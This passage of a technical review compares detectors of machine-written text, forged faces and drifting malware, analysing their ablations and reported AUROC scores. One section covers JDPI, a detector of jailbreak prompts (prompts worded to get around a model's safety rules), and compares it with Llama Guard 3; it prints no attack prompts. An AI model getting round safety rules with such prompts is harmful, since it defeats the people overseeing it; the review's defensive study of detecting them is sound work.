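The interaction is positive each time, at 9 to 12 points. The comparison is approximate because the version with neither loss also lacks the classification loss on the altered copies.

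F1 also depends on the threshold, so a detector can rank texts well and still have a low F1. With XLM as the source and GROVER as the target, ConDA had an AUROC of 0.980 but an F1 of only 44. It ranked almost all the machine articles above the human ones, but the threshold was in the wrong place. Some of the gains in F1 may therefore come from scores moving across the threshold rather than from better ranking.

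Bhattacharjee and colleagues also tried ConDA on news articles they generated with ChatGPT from real headlines. AUROC ranged from 0.626 with XLM as the source to 0.877 with FAIR. With three of the six sources, ConDA scored below the 0.715 of an existing detector trained on GPT-2's output. A user with only unlabelled ChatGPT data could not have known which source to choose.

### EAGLE and the unseen sixth generator

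EAGLE, by an overlapping team, uses the same six generators but no target text. It replaces the MMD loss with a domain discriminator behind a gradient reversal layer. The discriminator is a single linear layer that maps RoBERTa's 768 features to the five source domains. It can therefore only detect domain information that a linear rule can read. The full objective is

$$\frac{\lambda_1}{2}\big(L_{\text{class}}+L'_{\text{class}}\big)+\lambda_2L_{\text{con}}+\lambda_3L_{\text{dom}},$$

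where the reversal layer flips the gradient of the last term before it reaches RoBERTa. The contrastive loss is self-supervised, as in ConDA.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues compared EAGLE with ERM on the pooled source data and with an ensemble that averages the scores of five detectors, each trained on one generator. A detector trained on labelled text from the target generator gives an idea of the best achievable result. The table shows AUROC on the unseen generator, averaged over three runs.

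| Unseen generator | Pooled training | Ensemble | EAGLE | Trained on the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTRL | 0.902 | 0.801 | 0.984 | 1.000 |
| FAIR | 0.797 | 0.836 | 0.896 | 0.999 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.995 | 0.993 | 0.940 | 0.998 |
| GPT-3 | 0.976 | 0.951 | 0.983 | 0.988 |
| GROVER | 0.895 | 0.702 | 0.912 | 0.996 |
| XLM | 0.864 | 0.978 | 0.980 | 1.000 |
| Average | 0.905 | 0.877 | 0.949 | 0.997 |

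EAGLE beat pooled training on five of the six generators, and its average score over all six was 0.044 higher. It did clearly worse on GPT-2 XL, scoring 0.940 against 0.995, possibly because GPT-3, one of the sources, is a close relative of GPT-2. A pooled detector can reuse the quirks that the two models share, while EAGLE's discriminator penalizes features that distinguish GPT-3 from the other sources. However, EAGLE was slightly ahead in the opposite case, with GPT-3 as the target and GPT-2 XL among the sources, which gives this explanation little support.

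EAGLE's average was also higher than ConDA's average of 0.928 over all 30 pairs, even though ConDA had unlabelled text from the target generator. EAGLE had labelled text from five source generators instead of one, so the variety of sources may have helped more than a sample of the target. In a separate test with three, four and five sources, EAGLE generally improved as the number grew.

The gains are less certain because Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose the settings by grid search without stating which data they used to compare them, and did not report how much the scores varied between runs. Their evidence that the features became invariant is a t-SNE plot, and they did not train a fresh probe to check it.

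### What each loss contributed

The ablation covers three of the six unseen generators.

| Training | CTRL | GROVER | XLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither loss | 0.902 | 0.895 | 0.970 |
| Discriminator only | 0.763 | 0.883 | 0.932 |
| Contrastive loss only | 0.948 | 0.814 | 0.968 |
| Both losses | 0.984 | 0.912 | 0.980 |

The discriminator alone lowered AUROC for all three generators, including by 0.139 for CTRL. The contrastive loss alone raised AUROC for CTRL, lowered it for GROVER and barely changed it for XLM. Combining the two gave the highest AUROC for all three generators. The interactions are 0.175, 0.110 and 0.050, so the losses complement each other by the four-cell test.

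This result may have a simpler explanation, because the version with only the discriminator also lacked the classification loss on the altered copies and so had no synonym-replaced text. Perhaps adversarial training needs that extra labelled text to stay stable, and the contrastive loss adds little. A run with the discriminator and both classification losses, but no contrastive loss, would distinguish between the two explanations.

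The XLM column also has two scores that conflict. Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe the version with neither loss as essentially the same as pooled training. Their scores agree for CTRL and GROVER, but for XLM the version with neither loss scores 0.970 and pooled training scores 0.864. If 0.864 is correct for both, the interaction for XLM changes from $+0.050$ to $-0.056$. If 0.970 is correct for both, EAGLE's lead over pooled training on XLM shrinks from 0.116 to 0.010, and its average lead across the six generators falls from 0.044 to 0.027.

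### Transfer to GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Claude

Bhattacharjee and colleagues then tested whether detectors trained on the old generators could detect news articles by three models that were recent at the time. They trained six detectors, each using a different five of the six old generators as sources. For GPT-4, they collected 2,000 human articles and had the model write one for each headline. The table gives the percentage of machine articles that the detectors caught.

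| Target | Pooled, average | Pooled, best choice | EAGLE, average | EAGLE, best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 75% | 98% | 86% | 99% |
| GPT-4 | 33% | 64% | 58% | 99% |
| Claude | 37% | 69% | 41% | 97% |

A defender could not have identified the best choices without labelled text from the new model, so the average is a fairer guide to what to expect. For GPT-4, the average was 58%, with a standard deviation of 37 points across the six choices. One choice caught 99% of the articles, while the other five averaged only about 50%. For Claude, the other five averaged 29%. Leaving out a single old generator could therefore determine whether the detector worked.

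The table also lacks a false positive rate, the share of human articles that the detector wrongly flags. A detector that flags every article catches 100% of machine text, so these percentages alone do not show that EAGLE separated human from machine text better than pooled training did. EAGLE may have given higher scores to all recent news articles. The ensemble caught only 1.6% of GPT-4's articles on average. This may be another threshold failure, since the ensemble's AUROC on the older generators was usually far above chance.

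### Unseen models and topics in recent benchmarks

The benchmarks of 2025 and 2026 cover more generators and kinds of text. In *Detecting the Machine*, the RoBERTa detector that transferred well between generators also kept most of its ranking ability when the collection of questions changed as well. Trained on ChatGPT's answers in one collection and tested on Mistral-7B's answers in another, it had an AUROC of 0.974, but its accuracy at the standard threshold of 0.5 was only 79.7% because it gave many human answers high scores. The change of collection was also fairly mild, since about 69% of the question-and-answer pairs in the training collection came from the Reddit forum that supplied all of the other.

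A detector with a good AUROC can also raise many false alarms. When *Detecting the Machine* tested a BERT-based detector on answers from a small unseen Qwen model, the AUROC was 0.917, about the same as EAGLE's on GROVER. The detector would have had to flag 33.5% of the human answers to catch 95% of the machine ones.

The same study checked whether generators whose text differs more from ChatGPT's are harder to detect, as a simple reading of the Ben-David bound would suggest. It measured the distance between each generator's answers and ChatGPT's in DeBERTa's features. Greater distance went with a smaller loss of AUROC for all three distance measures in both collections, although only one of the six correlations was statistically significant. Text from the Qwen models was the closest to ChatGPT's and caused the largest losses. These distances don't measure how close each generator's text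 is to human writing. Text can differ greatly from ChatGPT's without being harder to detect, provided it is no closer to human writing.

In *WAVEDETECT*, Liu, Qin and colleagues (2026) tested detectors on text from later versions of commercial models and on medical and legal texts. Their own detector uses a small language model to estimate the probability of each word in a text, splits the sequence of probabilities into fast and slow variations, and classifies the resulting pattern. It has no loss for aligning domains. They trained one version on text from 11 older generators and another on a larger set that also included altered texts and text sampled from the generators in other ways. Binoculars, a rival detector, compares how predictable a text is to two language models and needs no training on labelled text. The table gives AUROC, averaged over several versions of each model.

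| Detector | GPT-4o | GPT-4 | Claude Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Medical and legal text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's RoBERTa detector (2019) | 0.622 | 0.687 | 0.687 | 0.313 | 0.425 |
| Binoculars | 0.836 | 0.828 | 0.841 | 0.801 | 0.923 |
| WaveDetect, basic training set | 0.854 | 0.840 | 0.877 | 0.784 | 0.826 |
| WaveDetect, larger training set | 0.815 | 0.801 | 0.818 | 0.739 | 0.956 |

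The 2019 detector, trained only on GPT-2's output, scored below chance on Gemini and on the specialised texts, so it tended to rank human texts as more machine-like than machine texts. The larger training set helped WaveDetect with new topics but hurt it on new model versions, so more varied training data does not help with every kind of shift. Binoculars was competitive throughout, which makes it a useful baseline, because a trained detector that can't beat it on an unseen generator has gained little from its labelled training data.

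Even on text from generators seen in training, WaveDetect misses many machine texts when false alarms are strictly limited. The version with the larger training set had an AUROC of 0.979 on new text from its 11 training generators. With a threshold that wrongly flagged one human text in a thousand, it caught 54.7% of the machine texts, compared with 35.8% for Binoculars. A university checking student essays would need a limit roughly this strict.

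*DetectAnyLLM* (Fu, Guo and Li, 2025) introduces MIRAGE, a benchmark built from 17 generators, 13 of them commercial. It contains text that a model wrote from scratch and human text that a model polished or rewrote. Existing detectors that scored above 0.9 on older benchmarks did much worse on it. The paper's own detector measures how much more probable a text is under a language model than variants sampled from that model. Training pushes this difference towards zero for human text and towards a fixed positive number for machine text. The detector reached an AUROC of 0.935 on one part of MIRAGE. The reported improvement of up to 70% is relative to the gap between the earlier score and a perfect one, so a rise from 0.78 to 0.935 would count as 70%.

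All the generators in these benchmarks date from 2025 or earlier, so the results do not measure how well detectors work on models from late 2026. People can also rewrite machine text to avoid detection, which is a separate problem from detecting text from new generators.

### DEER's case for keeping domain-specific knowledge

Unlike EAGLE, *DEER* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2025) defines domains by kind of text, such as news, reviews or scientific writing. The paper argues that a single detector trained on several domains loses clues that are useful in only some of them. Its pilot study compared a detector trained on two domains together with detectors trained on each domain separately. The specialised detectors caught more texts from their own domains. On a third, unseen domain, they also recognised some texts that the joint detector missed. The second finding is weak evidence by itself, because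 any two imperfect detectors make some different mistakes.

DEER adds small networks, called experts, on top of RoBERTa. Each source domain has five experts that learn only from that domain, and six more experts learn from all domains. Training updates RoBERTa together with the experts, so the domains are not completely separated.

A text from an unseen domain has no experts of its own, so DEER needs a rule for choosing among the existing ones. Choosing the most similar source domain did not work reliably in the pilot study. Ma and colleagues instead train a router by reinforcement learning. For each training text, the router chooses one source domain's experts and receives a reward equal to the probability they give to the correct class minus the probability they give to the wrong one. The program subtracts the average reward over all five source domains from this reward. If the reward is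 0.8 and the average is 0.5, the router gets $+0.3$ and becomes more likely to choose those experts for similar texts. To classify a new text, DEER combines the predictions of the experts from the domains that the router rates highest.

The study trained every detector on 10,000 texts from five domains and tested it on five others. The table gives F1 averaged over the unseen domains.

| Detector | F1 |
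|---|---|
| RoBERTa, ordinary training | 79.9 |
| EAGLE | 79.3 |
| DEER with shared experts only | 83.5 |
| DEER with domain-specific experts only | 83.8 |
| DEER with both, source domain chosen at random | 84.2 |
| DEER with both and the trained router | 85.7 |

EAGLE did no better than a RoBERTa model trained without any invariance loss. Its accuracy was 73.4%, and its F1 was well above that, which suggests that it often flagged human texts as machine-written. However, Bhattacharjee and colleagues designed EAGLE to detect text from new generators, and Ma and colleagues ran this comparison to promote a rival method.

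DEER outperformed ordinary training by almost 6 points, but only part of that lead supports the use of domain-specific knowledge. Shared experts, which involve no domain-specific knowledge, account for 3.6 points, and adding the domain-specific experts and the router contributed the other 2.2. Choosing the source domain at random lowered performance by only 1.5 points, so much of the benefit did not depend on finding the right experts for each text.

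Separate experts make it easier to add a new domain when labelled text from it becomes available. Ma and colleagues added one set of experts and trained only those and the shared ones, updating 13 million parameters instead of RoBERTa's 125 million. Performance on the old domains remained stable, whereas retraining all of RoBERTa on the new domain made it worse on the old ones.

### A contrastive detector of harmful prompts

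A related problem is to recognise prompts that ask a language model for harmful content, including jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get around a model's safety rules. Qiu and Li (2026), in *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures*, describe a detector called JDPI. It uses labels to form contrastive pairs but has no domain discriminator. For pairs $p$ from the same class and pairs $n$ from different classes, the loss is

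$$\log\Big(1+\sum_{p}\sum_{n}\exp\big[c\,(s_n-s_p)\big]\Big),$$

where $s$ is the cosine similarity of a pair and $c$ is a constant. The loss is small when every same-class pair is more similar than every pair from different classes.

After this training, the program groups the harmful and benign examples into clusters and keeps the centre of each cluster as a prototype. It classifies a new prompt by comparing the prompt's distances to the nearest harmful and benign prototypes. The contrastive training raised accuracy by 9 to 18 percentage points on the four datasets Qiu and Li tested.

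Qiu and Li compared JDPI with Llama Guard 3, a released safety classifier with 8 billion parameters. JDPI's AUROC was 0.17 to 0.31 higher, but they had trained a separate version of JDPI on examples from each dataset, while Llama Guard received no such training. The comparison shows the value of labelled data from the target dataset, which a defender facing a new kind of attack does not have.

Their transfer experiments come closer to that situation. Accuracy was about 80% to 95% when the training and test data came from the same dataset, but it averaged 71.9% over the 12 transfers between datasets. The two most successful transfers, both above 90%, were between datasets that shared some prompts. The other ten averaged 68.0%. On those ten, JDPI's AUROC was higher than Llama Guard's score on the same test data in six cases and lower in four, and its average lead was only about 0.04.

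A conventional classifier using the same features averaged 70.3% over the 12 transfers. JDPI wrongly flagged fewer benign examples than this classifier (33% against 47%) but missed more harmful ones (26% against 17%), so the better choice depends on how serious each mistake is.

Some of the loss in transfer comes from differences in labelling. In the BeaverTails dataset, each label applies to a question and its answer together, so the same question can be labelled harmful with one answer and benign with another. A detector trained on prompts alone has learned a different task. This is a form of conditional shift, which matching the datasets' features would not resolve.

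## Detecting forged faces and drifting malware

Forged-face detectors have much the same problem as detectors of machine-written text. New ways to swap a face or change its expression keep appearing, so the domains are usually forgery methods. In malware detection, the domains are usually time periods.

### Trident's matched triplets

*Trident* (Kara, Dundar and Güdükbay, 2025) combines a triplet loss with a gradient reversal layer. Its training data come from FaceForensics++, which contains 1,000 real videos and 4,000 forgeries made from them, 1,000 by each of four methods (Deepfakes, FaceSwap, Face2Face and NeuralTextures).

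All three frames in a triplet show the same person. If the anchor is a real frame, the positive is a real frame from another moment, and the negative is a forged frame from the same moment as the anchor. If the anchor is forged, the positive is a forged frame from another moment, and the negative is a real frame from the same moment. The anchor is likely to resemble the negative more than the positive in pose and lighting, so the network must ignore these and rely on traces of the forgery. The published formula subtracts the margin where the standard triplet loss adds it, which is probably a misprint.

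The features also go to a discriminator and a classifier. The discriminator sits behind a gradient reversal layer and is trained to identify the forgery method. The classifier labels each image real or forged, but its gradient does not reach the feature extractor, so only the triplet loss trains the features to separate real images from forged ones. Kara and colleagues detach the classifier to keep it from making the features depend on the quirks of particular forgeries.

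The table shows the AUROC as each part is added to an EfficientNet-B4, a convolutional network. The networks in the first column were trained only on Deepfakes and NeuralTextures, then tested on all four methods. Those in the last column were trained on all four methods and tested on DFD, a separate collection released by Google.

| Training | Two methods, tested on four | All four methods | DFD |
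|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 0.736 | 0.950 | 0.782 |
| With triplets | 0.751 | 0.961 | 0.844 |
| With triplets and reversal | 0.965 | 0.967 | 0.867 |
| With triplets, reversal and detached classifier | 0.965 | 0.979 | 0.874 |

The rise in AUROC from 0.751 to 0.965 understates the improvement on unseen forgery methods, because half the forgeries in that test came from familiar ones. With equal numbers from each method, the overall AUROC is the mean of the four methods' AUROCs. If the ordinary classifier scored about 0.95 on the two familiar methods, it averaged only about 0.55 on the two unseen ones. With triplets and reversal, the average on the unseen methods must be at least 0.93, since the familiar ones can score at most 1.

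On DFD, where the people and filming conditions change as well as the forgery method, the triplet loss accounts for 0.062 of the gain and gradient reversal for 0.023. The discriminator seems to help most when only the forgery method changes.

Another version complicates this reading because it scored 0.960 in the two-method test with triplets and what Kara and colleagues call "adversarial loss", but without the reversal layer. They do not explain how they used this loss to train the features. If they added the discriminator's loss without reversing its gradient, nearly all the gain would come from training the features to distinguish forgery methods, which is the opposite of the reversal layer's purpose.

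### Are Trident's features independent of the forgery method?

Kara and colleagues attribute the gains to "forgery-agnostic" features, which should indicate that an image is forged but not how it was forged. However, "real" is one of the discriminator's five classes, so fully invariant features would be the same for real and forged images, and no classifier could use them to tell the two apart.

The triplets contain equal numbers of real and forged images, so if the four forgery methods are equally common, the entropy of the discriminator's labels is $\ln 4$, or 1.39 nats. Whether an image is real or forged accounts for $\ln 2$ of that, or half. With two forgery methods, it accounts for two thirds. Much of the information that the reversed gradient acts to remove is therefore the signal that the triplet loss acts to create. A discriminator trained only on forged images would avoid this conflict.

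The final features also appear to depend on the forgery method. In a t-SNE plot of the full system, Kara and colleagues find five clusters, one for real images and one for each method, and present this as a success. Forgery-agnostic features should form two groups, with the four methods mixed in one of them. Because t-SNE does not use the labels, clear separation by method is good evidence that the features still encode it, although overlap would prove little. The triplets may be partly responsible, since the published procedure does not require the two forged frames in a triplet to come from different methods.

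Kara and colleagues give no AUROC for reversal without triplets, only a plot in which they see better separation between real and forged images than after ordinary training. But this version also has the detached classifier, so nothing in its training rewarded that separation. The four-cell test is incomplete without the missing AUROC. Reversal may not help by itself, since the discriminator alone lowered the AUROC in all three of *EAGLE*'s ablation tests.

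Results on other datasets are mixed. The next table compares detectors that were all trained on FaceForensics++ and tested under the common rules of DeepfakeBench. Celeb-DF contains forged videos of celebrities, and DFDCP is an early release of the dataset for DFDC, Facebook's detection challenge. Effort is a rival detector that also starts from CLIP.

| Detector | Celeb-DF v1 | Celeb-DF v2 | DFD | DFDCP | DFDC |
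|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B4, ordinary training | 0.791 | 0.749 | 0.815 | 0.728 | 0.696 |
| Trident with EfficientNet-B4 | 0.761 | 0.754 | 0.874 | 0.840 | 0.698 |
| Effort | 0.904 | 0.850 | 0.899 | 0.813 | 0.821 |
| Trident with CLIP | 0.912 | 0.861 | 0.920 | 0.826 | 0.848 |

The convolutional version of Trident did clearly better than its backbone on two collections, about the same on two, and worse on Celeb-DF v1. The backbone scored 0.815 on DFD in this comparison but only 0.782 as the baseline in the ablation, so the ablation may overstate Trident's gain. Averaged over the five collections, Trident's training added 0.030 to the convolutional network's AUROC, and switching to CLIP added another 0.088. Kara and colleagues ran no ablation with CLIP, so we don't know how much the triplets and reversal contribute to that version.

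### DeepShield and synthesized forgeries

Cai, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DeepShield*, use a supervised contrastive loss with no discriminator. To make training more varied, they synthesize features of forgeries that do not exist. For each feature $z$ of a forged video, the program computes the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ over several clips. It then mixes these with the corresponding values from a video forged by another method and gives the feature the new mean and spread:

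$$z'=\sigma_{\text{mix}}\,\frac{z-\mu}{\sigma}+\mu_{\text{mix}} .$$

A second operation keeps the mean and increases the spread by 10%, which moves features slightly beyond the region that known forgeries occupy. Each batch contains four real videos, four forged ones and eight sets of synthesized features. The contrastive loss treats everything forged as one class, so it pulls together the features of different forgery methods and their mixtures. The printed formula includes no negatives, but Cai and colleagues cite the standard loss, so this too is probably a misprint.

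Another part of the system is trained on small patches. The program alters a copy of a real video, for instance in colour or sharpness, and blends the altered face back into the original. The blending determines exactly which pixels change, so the program can label each patch as real or forged.

After training on FaceForensics++, DeepShield reached an AUROC of 0.922 on Celeb-DF v2, 0.932 on DFDCP, 0.828 on DFDC and 0.961 on DFD. The same CLIP network with ordinary fine-tuning scored 0.854, 0.889, 0.784 and 0.953, respectively. DeepShield's scores are for whole videos, so they are not directly comparable with Trident's single-frame scores. The ablation averages the scores on Celeb-DF v2, DFDCP and DFDC.

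| Version of DeepShield | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Full system | 0.894 |
| Without synthesized features | 0.883 |
| Without synthesized features or contrastive loss | 0.876 |
| Without patch training | 0.858 |
| Without any of these | 0.842 |

The contrastive loss accounts for at most a small part of the improvement, and patch training mattered more. Removing the contrastive loss along with the synthesized features lowered performance by only 0.007 more than removing the synthesized features alone, and that difference also includes the effect of removing the blended videos from the main classification loss. Cai and colleagues varied the weight of the contrastive loss but never set it to zero. Raising it from 0.5 to 5 lowered the average to 0.888.

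Detectors were also trained on one forgery method and tested on another they had not seen. Across the twelve such pairs, DeepShield averaged 0.898, compared with 0.766 for WATCHER, another recent detector. Despite its high average, DeepShield can do poorly on a particular new forgery method. When trained on NeuralTextures and tested on FaceSwap, it scored only 0.633, while DCL, an older contrastive method, scored 0.793.

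### Suppressing the directions that identify a method

In *Suppressing Forgery-Specific Shortcuts for Generalizable Deepfake Detection*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) criticise methods that train for invariance without identifying which parts of the features cause failures. Shortcuts can then remain in the features and influence the decision. Trident's clusters are consistent with that criticism.

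Their own method first trains a linear probe to predict the forgery method from the features. Singular value decomposition, a standard way to find the main directions in a matrix, then picks out the few directions the probe relies on most. Only forged images have method labels, so the probe avoids the conflict created by Trident's "real" class.

Wang and colleagues use these directions in two ways. During training, they weaken the part of the gradient that lies along them. If $P$ projects onto the directions and $\nabla L$ is the gradient of the detection loss with respect to the features, the new gradient is

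$$\nabla L-\alpha P\,\nabla L ,$$

where $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1. With $\alpha=0.7$, the classifier can still learn from these directions, but at 30% of the usual strength. Unlike gradient reversal, this doesn't push the features to hide the forgery method. It only makes training less likely to reinforce features that reveal it.

The other technique does not require retraining the detector. It finds neurons that affect the real-or-forged decision and also respond strongly to the forgery method, then switches them off. The table gives the AUROC of an Xception network trained only on reenacted faces, in which a real face takes on another person's movements.

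| Version | Reenacted (seen) | Swapped | Fully synthetic | Edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.998 | 0.862 | 0.677 | 0.377 |
| Weakened gradient | 0.997 | 0.869 | 0.761 | 0.674 |
| Neurons switched off | 0.997 | 0.876 | 0.837 | 0.907 |
| Both | 0.992 | 0.846 | 0.740 | 0.764 |

The rise from 0.377 to 0.907 is the largest in the study, but it depends heavily on the network. Switching off neurons raised the corresponding score of a ResNet-50 only from 0.403 to 0.406 and slightly lowered that of an EfficientNet. The edited faces all come from one editing method. Combining the two techniques was worse than switching off neurons alone on all three unseen categories, perhaps because together they suppress too much. When training used fully synthetic faces, an older detector, SRM, averaged 0.917, while the best version of the new method averaged 0.909.

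In *RoGA*, Qiu, Jiang and Tan (2025) object to invariance modules for a different reason, arguing that extra regularization can hinder the ordinary classification objective. They instead slightly perturb the network's parameters for each domain and reward updates whose gradients agree with the unperturbed gradients. This adds no new module, although the agreement term is itself a kind of regularization. With a ResNet-34, RoGA scored 0.877 on Celeb-DF v1, well above the convolutional Trident, but only 0.753 on DFDCP, well below Trident. Neither they nor Wang and colleagues compare their method with an otherwise identical detector trained against a discriminator, so both criticisms are plausible but untested.

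### How malware drifts

Malware detectors lose accuracy as the programs they examine change, a problem security researchers call concept drift. New malware families appear and old ones fade. Programs within a family also change, for example to keep working after an operating system update. Legitimate software gains new functions too, so drift affects both classes. A realistic test therefore uses earlier programs for training and later ones for evaluation.

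Some malware behaviour persists even when the code changes. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TIF*, compare versions of Airpush, an Android program that displays unwanted advertising. Its code changed after Android 8.0 restricted background activity, but it still fetched advertisements from a remote address and showed them in the background. An unrelated family, Hiddad, did the same. A detector that recognised this behaviour could work across versions and families.

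Methods for handling drift differ in how much new data and labelling they need. Zheng and colleagues train once, on labelled apps with known dates. *Revisiting Concept Drift in Windows Malware Detection* (Li, Iyengar and colleagues, 2024) uses a small labelled sample from the new period. The detector in *SEED* (Amalapuram, Shresta and colleagues, 2026) keeps learning from a mixture of labelled and unlabelled programs.

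| Method | Older data | New data | New labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Fully labelled | A sample from each new period | 20 to 500 per update in the tests |
| Zheng and colleagues | Fully labelled, with dates | None | None, unless combined with regular updates |
| Amalapuram and colleagues | 20% labelled | Unlabelled programs from each new period | Labels for the most uncertain programs |

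### Adversarial adaptation between old and new malware

Li and colleagues represent a program as a graph of instruction blocks and the jumps between them. A graph neural network turns the graph into a feature vector, and a discriminator uses the vector to classify the program as coming from before or after the drift. They train the network to produce features that make the discriminator predict the wrong period, rather than using a reversal layer. This is the kind of steeper loss that Ganin and colleagues mention. The method uses no contrastive loss.

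In one test, the researchers treated a malware family as new and left it out of the older data. With 20 labelled programs from the new domain, average accuracy was above 98%. They found that the benchmark's families were poorly separated, so a supposedly new family could closely resemble a familiar one. After they regrouped the programs into more distinct clusters, accuracy was still about 96%. An existing detector, trained on the old data and then on the new labels, was more sensitive to the regrouping and lost up to 5.8 points.

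The features in the first test are unlikely to have been fully invariant. Malware made up about 55% of the source data and 26% of the target data. By the counting argument for unequal class proportions, a detector with invariant features and 98% accuracy on the target would misclassify more than a quarter of the source programs, even though it was trained on them. Partial alignment is the more likely explanation for the good results.

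A more realistic test used malware collected in 2024, with March to May as the older data. Li and colleagues updated the detector with labels from July and tested it on August, then updated it with labels from August and tested it on September. With about 200 labels a month, it matched the 77% to 79% accuracy of existing detectors trained on 75% of the test month's own malware. Continued training without a discriminator needed 500 labels to do the same. The existing detectors did not also learn from the March-to-May data, so their accuracy isn't a true upper bound, although Li and colleagues call it one.

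Only the malware in this test had dates. The legitimate programs came from clean Windows installations and common applications, and Li and colleagues divided them between the time periods at random. The test therefore does not measure whether changes in legitimate software would cause false alarms.

The discriminator also helps less as labels accumulate. One comparison represented each program by 965 measured properties instead of a graph. With 20 new labels, adversarial training was 3.1 points more accurate than the best alternative. Its lead fell to 0.3 points with 300 labels and disappeared with 500.

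### Temporal invariance with contrastive proxies

TIF treats each month of training data as a domain. Its contrastive loss compares apps with learned reference points (proxies) instead of with one another. Each class has several proxies, and training pulls each app towards one of them. Other loss terms spread out the proxies within each class and keep the centres of the two classes apart. Different malware families can therefore occupy different regions, whereas the standard supervised contrastive loss would pull them all together.

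Training has two stages. The first applies the classification and contrastive losses within each month. The second applies them to all months together and adds a penalty based on invariant risk minimization:

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{e=1}^{M}\left(\frac{\partial R_e(s_e f)}{\partial s_e}\bigg|_{s_e=1}\right)^2 .$$

$M$ is the number of months, $R_e$ is the classification loss for month $e$, and $s_e$ is a number that multiplies the model's output $f$. If the model is overconfident in March, shrinking its output would lower the March loss, so the derivative with respect to $s_e$ is not zero and the penalty rises. The penalty favours a model whose output needs no rescaling in any month. Unlike a domain discriminator, it does not require the features to have the same distribution every month.

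Zheng and colleagues trained detectors on Android apps from 2014 and tested them on apps from 2015 to June 2025. They measured performance with AUT, the average of monthly F1 scores. The table gives AUT for a neural detector based on properties such as permissions and system calls, in an ablation that ends in 2023.

| Training | 2015 | 2020 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.859 | 0.700 | 0.638 |
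| Contrastive loss in the first stage | 0.902 | 0.719 | 0.637 |
| Contrastive loss in both stages | 0.913 | 0.731 | 0.658 |
| Contrastive loss in the first stage, then invariance penalty | 0.900 | 0.743 | 0.662 |
| Full TIF | 0.928 | 0.732 | 0.665 |

Most of the early gain comes from the contrastive loss. When both stages use that loss, the invariance penalty adds 0.015 in 2015 but only 0.001 in 2020. There is no result for the penalty without any contrastive loss. TIF slows the decline but doesn't stop it. In the main results, its score falls to 0.654 by 2025, compared with 0.616 for ERM. The gains were smaller for malware families absent from the training data than for new versions of familiar ones.

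A contrastive loss does not always help. Guided Retraining, which applies a supervised contrastive loss to difficult examples, lowered the same detector's score to 0.814 for 2015 and 0.416 for 2025. Zheng and colleagues suggest that its effect depends on the number and kind of difficult examples in the training set.

TIF can also reduce the labelling needed for regular updates. Between 2015 and 2021, it needed 38 updates, while an existing contrastive detector needed 65. Each update added 100 labelled apps, so TIF required 3,800 labels instead of 6,500. But the experiment updated a detector whenever its true F1 on the next month's apps fell below 0.90, which can't be measured without labelling those apps. A deployed system would need another way to decide when to update, and the saving might differ.

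### Continual detection with few labels

The contrastive detector in that comparison, by Chen, Ding and Wagner (2023), combines a hierarchical contrastive loss with active learning, in which a program chooses the examples an analyst should label. Amalapuram and colleagues found that the detector depends heavily on complete labels. They measured performance by the area under the precision-recall curve, averaged over the test months. This area is larger when a detector finds more of the malware with fewer false alarms.

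| Data | Contrastive, full labels | Contrastive, partial labels | SEED, partial labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| BODMAS (Windows) | 0.795 | 0.613 | 0.810 |
| AndroZoo (Android) | 0.879 | 0.780 | 0.855 |

SEED pairs each unlabelled program from a partly labelled period with a suitable labelled program, then trains the detector to give the two similar features. It uses no contrastive loss. To choose the partner, it compares programs along the main directions of variation in earlier data. If the partner belongs to the wrong class, training on the pair could reinforce a mistake, as can happen with predicted labels in domain adaptation.

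When a new period has no labels, SEED selects the programs that differ most from what it has learned and sends them to an analyst to label. Amalapuram and colleagues estimate that an analyst can handle about 80 programs a day. Once the selected programs are labelled, training continues as before. SEED also stores some earlier examples and replays them during training so that the detector does not forget older malware. It waits before storing new examples because their labels may change.

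SEED's advantage over contrastive training depends on the data. Amalapuram and colleagues suggest that the contrastive method needs meaningful groups within the data, such as malware families, and that the BODMAS dataset may lack them. On a third dataset, APIGraph, SEED was only competitive with the contrastive method trained on partial labels.
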